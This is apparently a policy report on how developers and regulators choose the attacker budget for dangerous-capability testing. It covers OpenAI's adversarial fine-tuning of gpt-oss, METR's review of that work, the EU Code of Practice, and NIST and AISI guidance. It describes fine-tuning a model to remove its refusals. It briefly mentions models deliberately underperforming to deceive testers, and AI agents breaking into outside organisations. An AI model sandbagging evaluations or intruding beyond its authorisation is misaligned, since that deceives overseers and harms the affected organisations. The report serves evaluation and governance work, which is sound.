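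Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who has technical skill, strong training infrastructure and the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Their example of a computing budget is "7 figures USD in GPU hours", which can mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million.

OpenAI used its own most effective reinforcement-learning methods and the training system it uses for its reasoning models, rather than trying to imitate this adversary's tools. Its rationale was that this would show what the most sophisticated actors could do. The main account of the training doesn't give the cost of OpenAI's runs, so readers can't compare its spending with the imagined attacker's stated budget.

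The team worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risk areas that OpenAI tracks. They left out the third, self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to OpenAI's High level there and they didn't expect modest fine-tuning to change that.

#### What the fine-tuning achieved

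The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general science questions. The team then trained it to do better in biology, using a web browser and a mix of public, internal and synthetic data. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and a command-line environment.

It compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level. For biology, it also compared them with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the main biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a user might get by evading the model's safeguards.

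| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with rival open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems in protocols that are not online) | Worse | Clearly better |
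| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | Not compared |

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. On the long-form questions, the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline, while the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so tests of the released version alone would not have shown what the model knew. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had built a dataset for that skill. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 54% on ProtocolQA.

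In biology, the team had many copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most popular answer, but this extra test-time compute did not improve scores.

After cybersecurity training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. The team tried several other techniques, but none added more than four percentage points.

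Repeated attempts were another way to spend money. The team fitted a curve to its results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. A well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws could afford that, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't make that many attempts, so more money wouldn't help them much.

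#### Where the test fell short of its own attacker

The team lists several reasons why it might have underestimated the model. The training data was small and left out some skills. In cybersecurity, for example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The software supporting the model was simple, and other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents. An attacker might also gain by restoring biology data that OpenAI had removed before the original training. The team treats this possibility as open, though it had some evidence against it because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data.

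Most of these gaps concern data and software, which money can only partly buy. OpenAI assumed an adversary who could gather data on the dangerous subject, but its own team gathered only a limited amount in the time it had. OpenAI was probably at least as strong in training methods as the adversary it described, but it may have been weaker in data, and a larger computing budget would not have corrected that.

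#### The release decision

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was already possible. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI also considered threat models, the available safeguards and other evidence.

Two arguments supported the release. First, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Second, open-weight models of similar ability already existed, although the team hadn't fine-tuned those and so underestimated what they could do at worst. The researchers warn against relying on the second argument alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

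The researchers hoped their approach would guide other developers of open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues recommended a similar test in 2026.

### What METR could change

Before the release, OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers a chance to criticise its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned first as a trial. After questioning OpenAI's researchers in a meeting, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss after receiving them.

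OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. By contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can work on it for years. The deadline probably ruled out slow data collection by experts, which the OpenAI team later acknowledged its work lacked. METR also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

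OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considered the sixth urgent one only partly addressed.

OpenAI decided for itself which attackers to cover and did not ask METR whether gpt-oss would be dangerous if used by someone with more resources than the adversary OpenAI assumed. METR gives an example that OpenAI's threat model omits, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result. The start-up might intend no harm, but an attacker could then download its version without paying for the retraining.

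METR asked OpenAI to clarify what computing power, machine-learning skill and access to data it assumed for attackers with few resources. OpenAI responded by publishing its threat model, and METR counted the request as met. METR influenced whether the assumptions were made public, but OpenAI still chose the seven-figure budget. The published threat model also describes an attacker with a lot of computing power, so it only indirectly addresses METR's question. One could argue that the larger budget covers poorly resourced attackers as well, since anything that a small budget achieves should also be possible with a large one.

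METR had the most influence on the test procedure. It concentrated on ProtocolQA because that was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a small error there could have affected whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also recommended training on material closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added synthetic protocols with deliberate errors. Without them, the fine-tuned model might have scored lower on ProtocolQA, which would have made the attacker look weaker.

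METR also asked how results changed with more test-time compute and how often the model had refused before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI published a plot for one test and results for a version trained only to stop refusing. Those results let a reader separate what an attacker gains by removing refusals from what further training adds.

METR reviewed the method from documents and meetings, while SecureBio worked with OpenAI on running tests and so had some part in measuring the fine-tuned model. Neither arrangement let the outside organisation decide what score would be too high.

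The criteria for classifying a model as High became the main disagreement. METR asked OpenAI to state them clearly, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it reaches its judgement holistically. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. Readers of the assessment can therefore see the assumed attacker and the scores but can't work out what score would have stopped the release.

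METR suggests that developers publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. It recognises that new tests make this difficult, so as a compromise it proposes that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. Zhang's proposal to fix the attacker's resources before testing follows the same reasoning. The two proposals would work best together, because a fixed budget offers little protection if the developer can still choose the threshold after seeing the score.

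METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions, and the published account included the criticism of the unpublished thresholds. However, OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. The passage was part of METR's discussion of the thresholds, so readers lost some evidence about the question METR and OpenAI disagreed on most.

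## What does the EU Code of Practice require, and whom does it leave to choose?

OpenAI's choice of attacker for gpt-oss and Anthropic's retreat from its 1% rule were company policy decisions. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models also have a legal duty to evaluate them, and a code of practice describes in detail how they can meet it. A developer that signs the Code promises to test its models with at least as much effort as the attackers in its risk scenarios could apply, but the developer writes those scenarios, so it still chooses the attacker.

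### The law and the Code

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could do harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) has required these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial tests. The provision does not indicate how strong the adversary should be.

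The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed the thirteen independent experts who led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people took part, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission stresses that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signatories can more easily show that they comply with Article 55, because the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. Other companies have to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code only until a harmonised European standard exists.

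The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with dangerous capabilities. That chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so probably well below 21 firms have duties under it. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are not on the list either.

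The chapter goes further than the policy of at least one signatory. METR's survey found no promise of full elicitation in xAI's policy, but xAI accepted a duty of that kind when it signed. Meta and G42 promise full elicitation in their own policies but have not accepted the Code's version.

### What Appendix 3.2 demands

The chapter breaks its ten commitments down into measures and appendices. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text. The rules on elicitation, in Appendix 3.2, combine a standard for technique with a minimum level of effort.

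Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by doing badly on purpose. The drafters' examples are adapting test-time compute, rate limits, and supporting software and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Because fine-tuning is only an example, a signatory doesn't have to use it in every test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside comparison of eight developers, also treats it as one possible measure. But a provider that planned to publish its weights would struggle to call its testing state of the art without any fine-tuning, now that OpenAI has published a method for it.

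The Code requires signatories to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model, including the tools customers are likely to connect to it.

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This definition covers the quality of a technique but not how much of it to use. A tester could run the best available fine-tuning method for an afternoon or for three months. The $10,000 and $1 million runs in the invented example could have used the same method and still led to opposite verdicts. The duty to "minimise" under-elicitation favours the larger run, but taken literally it sets no limit, since a tester can always spend more. The chapter's opening principles also require the scrutiny to be proportionate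 to the risk, but give no scale for deciding what is proportionate. So in practice, testers have to take the amount from the sentence about misuse actors.

That sentence refers to capabilities, which is better than a sum of money because capabilities can include skill, data and time. But the glossary has no entry for "misuse actor", and the Code doesn't explain what it means to match one. It could mean spending what the attacker would spend, or bringing the model to the level the attacker would reach. These may differ, since OpenAI's own training system may reach that level for less than an outsider would pay. The glossary supports the second reading, since it describes elicitation as work that allows accurate measurement of the capabilities people can likely attain. The first would be easier for an outside reviewer to check, because a company can show its spending but can only estimate what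 an attacker would have achieved. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's approach of testing with fewer resources and extrapolating would count as matching.

Refusals now matter less to the choice of attacker budget, because the chapter's definition of a model generally covers versions with few or no safeguards. Testing teams must also get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. An assessment should therefore count what the model can do without its refusals, even if it assumes a small budget. The size of the budget matters mainly when attackers train the model to add skills.

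### Who names the attacker

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" and lets them judge the appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines these as scenarios in which a systemic risk from the model might become real. They need not specify who acts or how much that actor can spend.

Suppose two providers have equally capable models. One bases its scenario on Zhang's radicalised microbiologist, who has less than $1,000, so it can meet the minimum with very little fine-tuning. The other bases its scenario on the well-funded team in Anthropic's footnote, so it must do far more. Both have matched the misuse actors in their own scenarios, but the first may have missed a danger that the second found.

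This rule is harder to apply when different people prepare and use the model. If a professional team strips an open-weight model of its safeguards and a novice then uses it, a provider could include the team in the scenario or mention only the novice. The rule is harder still to apply to METR's biology start-up, which publishes its retrained model. The start-up intends no harm, so on a plain reading it isn't a misuse actor and its spending doesn't count towards the minimum. It would probably not have to assess its version as a provider either, since the European Commission treats people who fine-tune a model as its providers only in exceptional cases, under a test based on a third of the original training compute.

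The Code limits the provider's choice by making four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It describes the weapons and cyber risks in two parts, covering models that lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors and models that increase the impact those actors can achieve. A provider that considered only novices would cover the first part but miss much of the second, because an expert team may gain in impact without needing help to get started. The Code also lists sources of risk that signatories should take into account, including how the provider releases the model, how easily people can remove its safeguards or steal it, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. A provider that published its model's weights would find it hard to defend its scenarios as appropriate if they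 covered only people using a chat window.

Loss of control need not involve a misuse actor. When it doesn't, the minimum has nothing to match, and only the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques remains.

Public bodies could influence the scenarios without rewriting the Code. When signatories identify risks, they have to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, and bodies that the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They also agree to read the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office. The Office could therefore publish a description of realistic attackers and their budgets, which signatories would have to consider but could depart from if they gave good reasons.

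### The attacker with a budget

The Code does describe an attacker in numbers, but for another purpose. Signatories must protect unreleased weights from theft, and the glossary gives figures for the outside criminals they must plan for, whom it calls "non-state external threats".

| | Outsider who tries to steal the weights | Attacker who fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | Whoever the provider's scenario describes |
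| Time | Several months | No figure |
| Money | Up to EUR 1 million on the operation | No figure |
| Starting position | Major cyberattack infrastructure, but no access to the target | No description |
| Provider's choice | Can add other attackers but can't leave this one out | Writes the scenario |

The provider sets its own Security Goal, which lists the attackers its defences should withstand. But the list must include both these outsiders and insider threats, because the glossary treats anything after the word "including" as a required minimum. The drafters could have written the fine-tuning rule the same way, setting a minimum attacker strength and letting providers assume stronger attackers.

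Theft was probably easier for the Code to address because RAND had already graded would-be thieves on a published scale, and the chapter cites RAND's report on securing weights as guidance. No comparable scale existed for people who fine-tune models, and experts had little evidence about what a given sum would buy. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came out almost four weeks after the Code.

The EUR 1 million figure would not apply directly to fine-tuning. It has to cover the whole operation. If the ten professionals each cost EUR 10,000 a month, six months of work would cost EUR 600,000, leaving EUR 400,000 for everything else. OpenAI's gpt-oss attacker had at least $1 million for computing alone. The skills needed also differ, since someone who can break into a company's network may know little about training a model and even less about biology.

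The two attackers can be the same group, though, because a group that can afford to steal a model can probably afford to fine-tune it. The chapter requires signatories to design their security against such a group, but not to assume that the group would fine-tune the stolen model. Signatories must also maintain their security measures only until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The only attacker that the Code describes in numbers therefore drops out of the assessment for open-weight releases, where fine-tuning is easiest.

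The drafting history suggests that a fixed figure for fine-tuning was unlikely. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. It had no key performance indicators (KPIs), the measurable targets that might have included a number of dollars or chip-hours. The drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The adopted elicitation rule likewise gives a provider considerable freedom in how it tests but requires it to explain to the AI Office what it did.

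### Checks on the provider's choice

#### Resources for the testers

Under Appendix 3.4, the people who run the tests should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, as shown, for example, by a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The provider must give them adequate access to the model, information, staff, engineering support and time. It must also give them enough computing power for "sufficiently long" runs, parallel tests and repeats. AISI found that cyber scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so a provider would have trouble defending a cap of a few million as sufficiently long for cyber tests.

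The Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, though only as an example. That period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, running them, fixing errors and analysing the results. It is longer than the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for METR's recommendations, but shorter than the months that some of the terrorist plots in Zhang's data took to plan.

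#### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators may not depend on the company financially or operationally, or be under its management. Signatories can go without them if a search fails, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk.

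External evaluators work under the same appendix as the provider's own team, so the minimum they must meet also depends on the provider's scenarios. The provider appoints the evaluators and gives them their time and resources. An evaluator can test harder than the scenario requires if its resources allow, and the provider has to address any higher score it reports, but the evaluator can't make the provider adopt a different scenario.

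After release, signatories must offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The access lets researchers with their own funding look for capabilities the signatories missed. But signatories can meet the duty through an API, which doesn't necessarily allow fine-tuning.

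#### A shortcut through older models

A provider can avoid both kinds of outside evaluation if it shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must not foresee any materially different scenario. A model on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

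The new model's assessment relies on whatever attacker budget the developer assumed for the old one, as with G42's presumption about weaker models. If the developer had tested the old model with little or no fine-tuning, equal benchmark scores would not show what either model could do after $1 million of fine-tuning. The drafters ask for a wide safety margin to cover uncertainty about the old model, but this helps only if the provider recognises the old budget as a source of uncertainty.

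#### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires providers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and safeguards that people might get around. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code does not specify its size.

A generous margin could compensate for a small budget, as it would in the invented example. But a provider that chose a small budget because it thought richer attackers unlikely would probably choose a small margin for the same reason. The two safeguards are independent only if someone else sets one of them, or if the provider has measured how larger budgets affect a comparable model.

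#### What the AI Office gets to see

The strongest check is disclosure. A signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe how the provider elicited the model, the results of all relevant evaluations, and the access and other resources that internal and external testers received. It must also compare the risks with safeguards to those of the fully elicited model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples. Another measure requires the provider to justify its safety margins in detail.

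An official with this report should be able to estimate how much the testers spent. However, no item in Measure 7.3 explicitly requires the provider to report the budget it assumed for an attacker. That budget might appear in the risk modelling results if the provider's scenarios are detailed enough.

The timing also differs from what Zhang and METR propose. Signatories must settle their Safety and Security Framework, which contains the risk tiers (the Code's version of capability thresholds), at least two weeks before release, and give it to the AI Office within five business days. This partly answers METR's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds, because at least the regulator sees the tiers in advance. But the Framework does not have to specify the attacker's resources, so a provider could still choose its attacker after seeing the first scores, and the Office would learn of the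 choice only from the finished report.

The public sees less, because companies publish summaries of their reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. Outsiders therefore rely on what companies choose to release. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, for example, records flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in weapons tests, both of which describe test-time effort.

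Signatories must also update their reports if, for example, the model gets more computing power for each task or better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. For their most capable models, they generally have to do so at least every six months. A new and cheaper fine-tuning method could therefore force a provider to revisit an old assessment. The provider could respond by restricting or withdrawing a closed model, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

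### What the AI Office can do about a low budget

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). For the first year of the Act's duties, the Office had promised not to reproach signatories still working towards full compliance. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

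If the Office suspected that a provider had tested against a $10,000 attacker when a $1 million one was realistic, its first step would be to ask the provider for evidence. The Commission can demand the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, and says providers who don't respond, or who mislead the Office, face fines. Signatories also agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to justify their choice of methods on request. Those records and justifications should include the reasons for choosing a particular attacker.

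If the answers are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how such an evaluation would run. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the highest level of access the provider's own employees have. It can have the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work. When the Commission chooses outside experts,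 it must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use a separate procedure under the EU's financial rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the regulation took effect.

Access to the weights matters most for the budget, because it would let the Commission or its experts spend more on fine-tuning the model than the provider did. The regulation lets the Commission demand a minimum speed and capacity from the provider's systems. It doesn't set a budget for the evaluators' own training runs or describe an attacker they should imitate. If the Office evaluated a model, it would have to choose an attacker budget too.

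#### Proving that a budget was too low

A higher score at a higher budget would not be enough to prove a breach, because the provider could reply that its scenario never included an attacker with that budget. The Office would then have to argue that the scenario was not appropriate, perhaps because the provider had ignored the part of the risk description about increasing an attacker's impact, or accept the scenario and show that the testers fell short of the attacker in it or used techniques behind the state of the art. It could also challenge the safety margin if the provider made too little allowance for under-elicitation.

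Evidence about technique should be the easiest to get. If a well-known method raises the score substantially and the provider didn't try it, the provider has little defence. An outside expert would spot a gap like Anthropic's omission of step-by-step prompting from some of its early tests. Deciding which attackers are realistic takes intelligence and judgement, so reasonable people could disagree. The legal basis is also indirect, because a provider has to have breached the Act itself. The Office would use the Code to interpret the duty in Article 55, and the provider could argue that it met that duty in another way.

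Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could owe up to EUR 600 million, far more than the cost of a seven-figure fine-tuning run. If a company is still reluctant to run a thorough test, the reason is probably the risk that the test will delay a release or show that the model has crossed a threshold, rather than the cost.

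*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as well as inspect it. Under the July regulation, it can impose restrictions even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests a breach. But it would need to know about the problem in time. Signatories normally send their reports by the day of release, and the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if they send a shorter interim version. For an open-weight model, the Office might read about the test budget only after thousands of people have the weights.

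#### The first requests

The Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

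In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests from the EU AI Office about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, gave security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use as examples of what the requests covered. She did not mention elicitation or attackers. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so the first enforcement dispute may be about the Act's scope rather than how well a company tested.

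The Commission has been building its capacity to evaluate models. In July 2026 it announced that the 60-member Scientific Panel had held its first meeting, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the AI Office on model testing, among other things. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes both steps. The Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, with results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. *Call for participants* asked experts about embedded evaluations, which usually means that outside evaluators work inside a developer. Both workshops concern who runs or checks the tests, and neither title suggests that the Office is about to define the attacker.

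The Office could describe attackers for each of the compulsory risks in guidance, which the chapter's drafters urged it to issue on a continuing basis as AI develops. It could also do so when it reviews the Code. It has undertaken to review it at least every two years, which would put the first review no later than July 2027. By then it should have many confidential Model Reports from which to learn what budgets providers have been assuming.

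## What do testing institutes and standards bodies ask for?

The EU Code leaves it to providers to describe the fine-tuning attacker, but any public body could publish a description. Government testing institutes are the obvious candidates, and they have written a good deal about how to test models. The three most relevant documents come from the UK's AI Security Institute, the US standards agency, and an international network to which both countries belong. The first two discuss attackers' resources, but none of the three gives a fine-tuning budget.

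### Three documents and their readers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, deals with attackers most directly. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually called AI 800-1, advises developers on models that people might deliberately use to harm the public. NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote it partly to carry out a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in the month the draft came out. NIST has not finished the document, and its web page *Guidelines* (2024) lists it as a second public draft with a comment period that ended in March 2025. NIST's announcement of that draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, describes the practices as voluntary.

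The AI Security Institute wrote its July 2025 elicitation protocol for its own researchers. It spent two months aligning its teams' practices, then published the resulting checklist, hoping others would build on it.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), is for independent evaluators, especially new ones. The Network's ten members are the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the US. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is the Network's first on best practice, and the members completed it around a meeting in Seoul in July.

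| Document | Intended users | Attackers described | Attackers' resources | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, elicitation protocol | Its own researchers, and others who choose to adopt it | None by type | Three ways in which attackers differ; no figures | Not among the techniques it lists |
| NIST, AI 800-1, second draft | Developers, voluntarily | Three example profiles for biology and chemistry; broad groups for hacking | Four things to assess; no figures | Recommended as one way to raise scores |
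| NAAIMES, best practice | Independent evaluators, voluntarily | None | Not covered | Not mentioned |

None of these documents binds a developer, but they could gain force indirectly. The EU Code refers to NAAIMES by its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If NAAIMES described a realistic attacker and the AI Office endorsed the description, signatories would have to take it into account when they identify risks. This may be the most direct way for an institute's expertise to shape a provider's scenario. In the United States, government purchasing could have a similar effect. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, so sellers could end up having to pass a test that CAISI favours.

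### Choosing the attacker

NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. A threat profile identifies the harmful task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. NIST also asks developers to record how they selected the profiles and why they think the profiles cover enough. The profiles are similar to the EU Code's risk scenarios, except that NIST always asks for the actor.

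For biological and chemical weapons, the draft gives three illustrative non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Zhang's radicalised microbiologist fits the second profile fairly well, but Zhang also states how much money and time the microbiologist has. NIST instead suggests that developers assess each actor's scientific skill, available time, ability to get materials and ability to use AI models. That last ability includes fine-tuning on private data, building tools, stealing weights and getting around safeguards. An assessor following this advice would have to consider whether a given attacker can fine-tune a model, which the Code doesn't explicitly require.

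The same appendix gives the government a role in choosing the attacker. NIST reasons that companies understand what their models can do, while government agencies have sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents. Agencies "can provide organizations with appropriate threat profiles for evaluation purposes". This is the only one of the three documents in which anyone outside the company helps choose the attacker. The help is optional, though, and NIST doesn't say what happens if the developer prefers its own profile.

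For hacking, NIST points developers to the categories defenders already use, which group attackers by motive and sophistication. Many of these attackers are active now, and security companies and governments publish reports on their methods. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's assumptions about hackers against known cases more easily than its assumptions about bioterrorists, because there have been few bioterrorist attacks.

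NIST says developers mainly need detailed biological and chemical profiles when a model may advance what malicious actors can already do. Otherwise, a simpler comparison with existing models will usually be enough. This saves work but is partly circular, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it advances those capabilities, and a test with little elicitation is more likely to show no advance. The developer could then skip the profile that would have called for a stronger test. Comparing the model with an older one has the same weakness as G42's presumption, since it carries over the older test's budget.

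#### Publishing the choice

A government might be reluctant to publish a description of an attacker because it could reveal intelligence or give attackers ideas. NIST thinks developers can usefully share broad categories of attacker and the characteristics they assessed, but should be careful with detailed profiles. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a paper that UK AISI summarises, argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding information such as dangerous test data and ways to defeat safeguards. Both approaches seem to allow publishing a budget like the one OpenAI published for gpt-oss. The intelligence behind such a budget would be more sensitive than the figure, so an agency could publish the figure and keep some of its reasons secret, although outsiders would then find the figure harder to challenge.

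#### Testing for several attackers at once

The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different types of attacker, who vary in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A tester could go further by measuring the model at several levels of effort and publishing all the results. Plain prompting might represent a novice, tools and supporting software a skilled user, and fine-tuning a professional team. In the invented example from the first section, the developer would publish all three rows, and someone else could decide which row to base the release decision on.

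This would separate the technical work from the judgement about who is dangerous, so different people could do each. It also doesn't usually require a separate test for each budget. A tester who lets a model run to 50 million tokens can usually see how many tasks it had solved by 5 million, unless the model paces itself according to its limit. With fine-tuning, the tester can similarly save copies of the model during training and test each one. But an attacker with a small budget would plan a short training run differently, so an early copy from a long run may understate what that attacker could achieve. The largest budget still determines the total cost of testing, and someone still has to choose it.

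### Closing the gap between tester and attacker

NIST advises developers to maximise a model's performance on evaluation tasks by "adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". If an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, developers should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". The Code's minimum is stricter, because under NIST's advice testers may use less effort or fewer resources than an attacker could and adjust for the difference, much as Microsoft does.

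NIST doesn't explain how to calculate that allowance. It acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. In its cyber appendix, it adds that once a model is public, attackers and security researchers will keep finding ways to improve it. No time-limited test can reproduce their combined work, according to NIST, and evaluators still need better methods for estimating its effect. AISI's curves of score against tokens have since provided a partial method for test-time compute, but nobody has published comparable curves for fine-tuning at budgets near $1 million.

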